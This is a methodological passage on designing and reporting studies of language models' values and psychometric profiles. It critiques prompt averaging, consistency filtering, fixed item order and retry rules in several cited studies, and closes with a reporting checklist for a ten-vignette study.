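Researchers often ask a question in several versions and average the answers. In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) asked five models how far an AI assistant should align with each of 56 values in 28 settings, such as healthcare in India. They prepared two versions each of the setting, the value statement with its answer options, and the instructions, and combined these into eight prompts. Each final score was the mean of up to eight answers on a scale from −2 to 2.

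The mean of the eight answers depends less on any one wording than a single answer does. But four answers of 1.5 and four of −1.5 have a mean of 0, the same as eight neutral answers. The model was also asked for its view of the value in one version of the value statement, and for its view of a character who holds that value in the other. The mean combines these two questions, even though a model could reasonably answer them differently.

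The researchers left missing answers out of the mean. If a model skips mainly the prompts that would have given low scores, its average rises. They also ran each prompt ten times on a subset of the data and found that the answers varied by less than 5%. This is good evidence that repeating a prompt gives similar answers, but it doesn't show that the eight prompts agree with one another.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) pools its results but also reports the difference between the versions. It reversed the answer scale in half of its samples from a small model, and the average answer differed by about 0.20 between the two directions on a 0-to-1 scale. A pooled average of 0.5 could therefore come from 0.6 in one direction and 0.4 in the other, which readers can see only if the study publishes both figures.

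Another approach is to keep only the cases in which the model gives the same answer to every version of the question. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, put 1,730 dilemmas to 20 models in four forms. One form asked the model to choose between two actions, and another asked whether the first action was better than the second. The other two repeated these questions with the actions in reverse order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same action in both orders of the direct choice for 96.1% of the dilemmas, and in all four forms for 82.7%. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 94.8% and 68.7%.

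To measure which values the models preferred, the study used only the dilemmas that a model answered the same way all four times. It also excluded models that were less consistent than Llama-3-8B, which was consistent on 47.4% of the dilemmas. The remaining models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time on average.

This filter removes answers that depend on the form of the question, but it also removes dilemmas on which a model has no firm preference. Suppose a model gives four matching answers on 47% of the dilemmas about truth and loyalty, and favours truth in 93% of those. If it splits evenly on the rest, it favours truth in only 70% of the full set. The filter also leaves a different set of dilemmas for each model, which makes comparisons between models less certain. Reporting how many dilemmas the filter removed, along with the results for the full set, would address both problems.

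### Fixed order, memory and retries

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models 157 items from seven questionnaires, in Chinese and in English, and ran everything five times. They always used the same order, but they sent each item as a separate request with no conversation history and disabled the models' memory where the provider allowed it.

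A fixed order does no harm if no information passes between requests. But if a provider's system did carry something over, a fixed order would produce the same carryover in all five runs, and the matching answers would look like evidence of reliability. Shuffling the items separately for each run takes little effort and would make any such effect appear as extra variation between runs.

When a model refused or gave an invalid answer, the researchers sent the item again until the model gave a valid answer or had made five attempts. 13.3% of items still remained unanswered. Retries make models look more willing to answer than they are. A model that gives a valid answer to an item 30% of the time has an 83% chance of giving at least one in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). A study of fairness judgements should therefore also count refusals on the first attempt.

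Shao and colleagues tested one set of instructions in April 2026 and another in late June. They note that differences in the results may partly reflect changes to the models in between. In the ten-vignette study, the researcher should avoid this problem by mixing the calls for all formats over the same few days.

### What to report

Readers need the following details to repeat a study or compare it with another. The examples describe the ten-vignette study.

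| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Format | Isolated, sequential and single-round, with the full text of every prompt |
| Order | Ten balanced orders with three sessions each; "yes or no" in two runs and "no or yes" in the third |
| History kept | All earlier questions and answers in sequential sessions, none in isolated calls; account memory off |
| Reasoning kept | Reasoning on, with the working deleted from the history before the next question |
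| Temperature | 1.0 in every format |
| Model version | The provider's exact identifier and the dates of the calls |
| Repeats | 30 answers per vignette and format in each run, with the number of refusals and the rule for retries |
| Results by format | The acceptance rate for each vignette in each format, next to the difference between two identical runs |
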